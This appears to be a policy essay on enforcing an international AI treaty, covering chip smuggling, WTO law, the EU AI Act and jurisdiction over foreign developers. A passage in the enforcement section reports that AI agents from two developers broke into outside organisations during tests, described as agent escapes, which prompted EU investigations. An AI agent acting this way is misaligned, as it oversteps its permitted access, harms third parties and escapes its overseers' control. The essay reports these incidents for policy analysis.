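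The other problem is that the United States might retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A testing requirement for American models could provoke the same threat. Members would need to promise in advance to support any country the United States singled out, and to apply the same tests to their own developers to make clear that the rule was about safety.

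### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction more than once. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China with a 25% fee on each sale, a decision that critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren called a sell-out of national security (Babic and Wong, 2026). The restrictions of November 2026 tightened the policy again and also covered chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A ban on hardware exports would not have covered these rentals, because a company can train a model on chips that never enter its country.

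Congress may tighten the controls further. In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks majorities in both parties would probably support restoring and strengthening the controls and acting against smugglers. He argues that this would help the United States if it ever negotiates an AI treaty with China. That is plausible, but only if Washington would relax the controls in exchange for compliance. So far it has used them to stay ahead of China and has not offered to relax them on those terms.

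Smuggling limits the effect of any ban. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Typical methods include false labels and resale by buyers in third countries.

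How much chip smuggling matters depends on the compute limit that members want to enforce. If one developer gathered 140,000 smuggled chips and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. With less than 1% of those chips, it could do so in a month. A ban on chip sales therefore could not keep a determined outsider below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would work better against the largest training runs. Even with all 140,000 chips, the developer could complete only about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and few smugglers could deliver that many chips to one buyer unnoticed.

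Better records would make chip controls harder to evade. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of AI hardware with a unique number for each chip. If sellers had to report every resale, inspectors could ask a company in a third country to show them the 5,000 chips it had bought last year. Controls on chip-making equipment are harder to evade than controls on chips, because a lithography machine is as large as a bus and needs regular service from its maker. But equipment controls take years to have an effect and give the outsider a strong reason to develop its own machines.

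### A small importer and a large producer

A small, wealthy state that imports all its chips might refuse to join a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If it already had 20,000 chips when members stopped selling to it, those chips could still reach the cap in about 35 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them two years, though, so the state could not approach the frontier without new chips. Its existing chips would also wear out and fall behind newer ones.

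Other pressures would affect this state sooner. Members could refuse its companies access to their best models and cloud services. The American shutdown of Fable 5 showed that a government can do this almost overnight. Members could also offer the state benefits for joining, such as the access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses that Scher and colleagues propose. They should send it incident warnings whether or not it joined. If the state objected to the treaty for reasons of prestige or sovereignty, members could copy Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol and keep trading with it as long as it followed the treaty's rules and let inspectors confirm this.

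All of this depends on the small state having no other supplier. If China stayed outside the agreement and sold it Chinese chips, a boycott by the members would mostly shift the state's purchases to China. The same would happen with American chips if the United States stayed outside.

China is an example of a large outsider with its own chips and home market, and American chip controls have already partly tested whether such pressure works on it. According to the Korea Times, the US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU about 5%. Yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Lee. The controls may have kept the gap from closing sooner, and a small difference in test scores can hide a larger one in practical use. But the controls have not stopped China from building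 models near the frontier, and they have encouraged it to make its own chips.

Wider trade sanctions against China would hurt members too, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports or closing its own market. Denying it access to members' models would add little pressure, since it would have little need for them. The Chinese government might accept a duty to test models or report incidents in return for looser export controls, because the duty would be a small burden and would help it avoid accidents at home. It is unlikely to accept a cap on training in return for looser controls unless the United States accepted the same cap.

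If the United States stayed outside the agreement, members would have to pressure the country with most of the world's AI computing capacity. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* counts 73 cutting-edge models released by American and Chinese developers in 2024, compared with 13 from everywhere else. American developers still depend on foreign chip factories, memory and lithography. The research group Forethought discusses a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies would keep supplying chips in return for continued access to American models. A similar deal could include testing rules. But South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose their biggest customers if they cut off supplies, and some of them rely on American military protection. Brookings advises middle powers to keep their collective aims modest and avoid confrontation with either superpower.

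| Measure | Small state that imports its chips | Large state with its own chips and market |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on trade in AI products | Weak unless it exports many of them | Costly to both sides; retaliation likely |
| Denial of chips and equipment | Keeps it from the frontier if no other supplier steps in | Slows it; encourages domestic production |
| Conditional market access | Strong for testing and audits | May change its companies' practices; unlikely to stop training |
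| Benefits reserved for members | Strong, especially access to models | Weak, since it has its own |

### What trade law allows

Most of these countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban imports or exports or to favour one member's goods over another's. States that joined an AI treaty could agree among themselves to set those rules aside, but the outside states that the measures target would not have agreed to this. The treaty's members would therefore need to rely on one of the exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), or on the similar ones for services.

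Article XX of the GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. To judge necessity, WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They also consider whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think bans based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI. Past cases give reason for more caution, since Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions* counts only two successes in 48 attempts to use this exception and its equivalent for services. Rangel wrote it for Public Citizen, a group critical of WTO rules, but a government would still have much to prove even if a more generous count were used.

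A WTO dispute over shrimp shows how a country can lawfully restrict imports based on the exporting country's rules. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way it required. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the United States had applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not others. The United States then accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective and kept negotiating, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure. An AI certification body should likewise accept different laws that achieve the same level of safety, and offer every country the same chance to qualify.

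Chip bans fit better under the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The exception applies only in certain situations, such as a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of it against Ukraine but held that panels could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no such emergency. A general fear of future AI systems might not qualify either.

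Article XXI also covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. Hospitals and armies both use AI chips, and Svetlicinii and Su regard the law on such dual-use goods as unsettled in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them. The safest legal basis is a separate clause for action that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. Members could rely on that clause if the Security Council ordered an embargo on chips, but the Council could not order one against the United States or China because each has a veto.

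Losing a case might not end a measure quickly. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The United States did this after the steel ruling. The EU, Japan and China are less free to do this in disputes with one another because they have joined a substitute appeals arrangement. If the EU banned Chinese AI products and China won its case under that arrangement, the EU would have to change the ban or accept Chinese trade retaliation that WTO rules allowed.

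## Binding companies, including those based outside

A treaty binds a company indirectly. The treaty obliges a state to control its frontier developers, the state's legislature writes that obligation into law, and a regulator applies the law. If the company is based in a non-party state, that state has no such obligation, and a party that wants to control the company must find other legal grounds.

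### From the treaty to the regulator

States often ratify a treaty well before they pass the laws needed to carry it out. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and international inspectors did not begin visiting commercial chemical plants there until 2000. Two decades after the convention took effect, more than a third of its parties had not adopted all the laws it requires. Some governments, including Britain's and Australia's, normally pass the necessary legislation before they ratify a treaty. An AI treaty could require each state to do the same and deposit its statute along with its ratification. That would slow entry into force, but ratification does little to restrain a state's developers until the state has a statute.

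A legislature can also weaken the duty. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives parties no such right. In an AI law, the most likely weakness is an exemption for state projects. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). If a party's law on a training cap had the same exemption, its defence ministry could exceed the cap without breaking domestic law. The state might be in breach of the treaty, but only the treaty's inspectors and the other parties could respond.

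The regulator also needs enough staff. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

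### Legal grounds for reaching a foreign company

International law lets a state apply its rules to a company when the state has a sufficient connection with the company or its conduct. Four kinds of connection matter most for frontier AI.

| Ground | What a party could regulate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Training, testing and use in data centres on its soil | The company can move |
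| Nationality | Companies incorporated there, and its own citizens, wherever they work | A foreign subsidiary usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home | Hard to use before the harm occurs |
| Sale in its market | Models that a foreign company offers to customers there | Does not cover models that the company only uses internally abroad |

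The effects ground for jurisdiction is most developed in competition law. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US antitrust law to a foreign aluminium cartel that had intended to affect US imports and had done so. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. A break-in at a European hospital by a foreign developer's agents might meet that test, but a training run abroad probably would not, because any harm might come years later or never.

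These grounds allow a state to make rules, but not to enforce them on foreign soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. An EU regulator can therefore order a Chinese company to hand over test records, but it cannot send inspectors to its offices in Hangzhou unless China agrees.

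### How the EU AI Act covers foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies mainly on the basis that they sell in the EU market. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the provider is established. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

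Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative established in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents and met its duties, keeps the documents for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative, unless the models have systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

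A foreign provider's representative gives the AI Office an address in Europe and may warn it if the provider breaks the rules. The Office can seize little from the representative, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over model providers. It can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Christoph explains that if a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

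The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. The article does not contain the lower maximum of 1% that Christoph gives for these failures. For a company that spends billions on training, losing the European market would usually be a more serious threat than the fine.

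### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set, on security, external evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

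The first serious test case concerns incidents in summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

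On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined any model provider under the Act. Its enforcement against social media companies suggests that a decision could take a long time. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

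The companies also have a substantial legal defence. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers Constantin cites think this puts the tests outside the law's scope. But Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, and Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development.

Two limits on the research exclusion in Article 2 help the Commission. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it should not cover later tests of that model, and it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a developer could say that it never intended its agents to leave the simulation. Drafters should therefore require parties to remove research exemptions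 that conflict with the treaty's duties on internal testing.

### The American foreign direct product rule

The United States can also reach foreign companies that have no American office or customers, through the technology they use. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad. There are several versions, but officials broadly ask three questions:

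1. Did the manufacturer use specified American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of that technology?
2. Is the product one that the rule covers, such as an advanced AI chip?
3. Is it going to a restricted country, company or use?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the manufacturer needs a US licence. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need permission from the US government to ship a chip to China, even if a Singaporean company designed it.

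In 2020 the United States applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC depended on American equipment and could not risk losing access to it. In October 2022 the United States extended the rule to advanced chips for China more generally. It can also impose large fines, and in 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. Still, in 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently ordered by another customer.

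American officials have also tried to extend the rule from chips to models. A January 2025 regulation would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the regulation and not enforce it, but a treaty could revive the approach. Parties could license chips on condition that every buyer respects the training cap wherever it operates.

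Copying the American rule would work only if the countries that control the technology joined. Kenya or Brazil could adopt the same wording, but no chip factory would have to stop work if either withheld its technology. The rule will also weaken as China develops its own chip-making equipment. Unlike the other grounds, it depends on where a product's technology came from, which many governments consider too weak a connection to justify jurisdiction over a foreign company.

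### What happens when a company breaks a voluntary promise

Companies can also agree to follow rules that a state might struggle to impose on them. The EU's Code of Practice, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, is partly voluntary. A company can refuse the code but must still meet its duties under the AI Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories to its AI code, but DeepSeek is not. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.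 According to Christoph's summary, the Commission has said that these companies can expect more requests for information, while signatories will receive "increased trust".

If a signatory breaks the code, the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. But the company loses its simplest evidence of compliance, and the Commission can investigate whether it also broke the Act. If it did, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the fine. For example, a signatory that skipped an external evaluation it had promised would have to show that it had assessed the model's risks equally well by another method, or face a penalty under the Act.

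The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, has no comparable law behind it. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable. A company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism and might lose government contracts, but it would not have broken any rule that a regulator could apply.

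Other American laws might still apply to some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affect a share price. These laws punish deception, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably not be liable under them. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 goes further. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A treaty could require each party to pass a similar law, which would also make promises like those from Seoul enforceable. But the penalty would need to be much higher, because $1 million is trivial for these companies.

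### A company that sells from a non-party state

Suppose a developer in a non-party state has worldwide sales of €20 billion, including €200 million in the EU, and the EU has implemented the treaty through a law like the AI Act. The AI Office could ask for the developer's test records, evaluate its model, order it to leave the market and fine it up to €600 million. National courts could enforce the fine against the developer's European bank accounts, property and unpaid customer invoices.

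Any further enforcement would depend on the company's home courts, and courts generally refuse to collect another state's fines. The American company Clearview AI, for example, built a facial-recognition database from online photographs. European privacy regulators have fined it tens of millions of euros, including €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch regulator then said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally responsible, which might at least affect where they travelled.

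Regulators can often do more through intermediaries, such as app stores, than by dealing with a foreign company directly. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The EU is taking a similar approach to apps that make fake nude images. On 2 December 2026, the day its ban took effect, the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about the apps' availability on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

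The EU would still be unable to restrict the company's training runs, its internal use of the model or its sales elsewhere. With only 1% of its sales in the EU, the company might also prefer to leave that market.

### A company that moves its training abroad

A company based in a party state might instead train its models in a non-party state, where it could rent chips rather than build a data centre. Its home government could not inspect the site, but it could still regulate the company on the basis of its nationality, fine it and prosecute its managers.

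The treaty should state this duty explicitly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to punish prohibited acts by their citizens abroad, but the clause applies only to natural persons and so omits companies. In an AI treaty, a clause could read:

> Each party shall prohibit any company incorporated in or managed from its territory from doing abroad what this treaty forbids within that territory. The company shall be liable for any subsidiary it controls.

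The second sentence deals with a company that sets up a subsidiary in the non-party state. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have likewise covered foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. The penalty falls on the American parent, whose assets the government can reach.

If the whole company moved abroad, its former home government would lose most of this power. It could still restrict exports of chips, code and model weights, and apply its law to citizens who kept working for the company. China has tried to use such powers against Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. After Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese technology export rules.

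A government must use export controls before the company leaves, since employees can copy weights in minutes. Once the weights, staff and chips are all in the non-party state, the former home government is in much the same position as any other party, and its main option is to restrict sales in its own market.

### A company that releases its weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU AI Act's safety duties, and the Act counts a free release as placing the model on the market. The EU and the developer's home government could therefore both fine the developer for releasing a model without testing it properly. They could also order websites in their territory to remove the files, and ban companies there from running the model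 for customers.

A recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act could not retrieve model weights that people had already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people kept sharing the weights. A recall would have even less effect after a deliberate release, when thousands of people might already have copies. Italy's action against DeepSeek had the same limit, because anyone could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them without the app.

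The rules also leave a gap for users who modify a model. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute and would not take on a provider's duties under this test.

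Nearly all control over open-weight models has to come before release, so the treaty should let the regulator prohibit publication if testers can remove the safeguards and the resulting model is dangerous. If the developer is in a non-party state and has no assets or customers elsewhere, the parties would have no practical way to stop publication. They could only prepare their hospitals, banks and power companies for what the model can do.

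### Blocking laws and companies that leave

Critics object that extraterritorial jurisdiction provokes other governments into protecting their companies. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions in November.

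Several governments now have permanent blocking laws. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended it to the renewed sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project that year because it could not risk losing its American financing. Blocking laws are therefore less effective when the foreign state controls something the company depends on.

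Laws that restrict sharing data with foreign authorities could obstruct an AI regulator. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If China applied this to requests from the European AI Office, a Chinese developer could be fined in Europe for refusing a request and penalized in China for complying.

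The United States has retaliated by other means. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, it imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Bloomberg warns that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions again.

Companies can also withhold their products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for images and text in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. That kept the product from European customers without restricting what Meta developed. But some withdrawals are temporary. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks.

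The objection is strongest against a small market acting alone, since a company loses little by leaving it. If many parties applied the same tests, a company would lose more by leaving, and passing once would give it access to all their markets. If a blocking law barred a company from sending its records abroad, the parties could accept an evaluation in the company's home country by experts whom both governments trusted.
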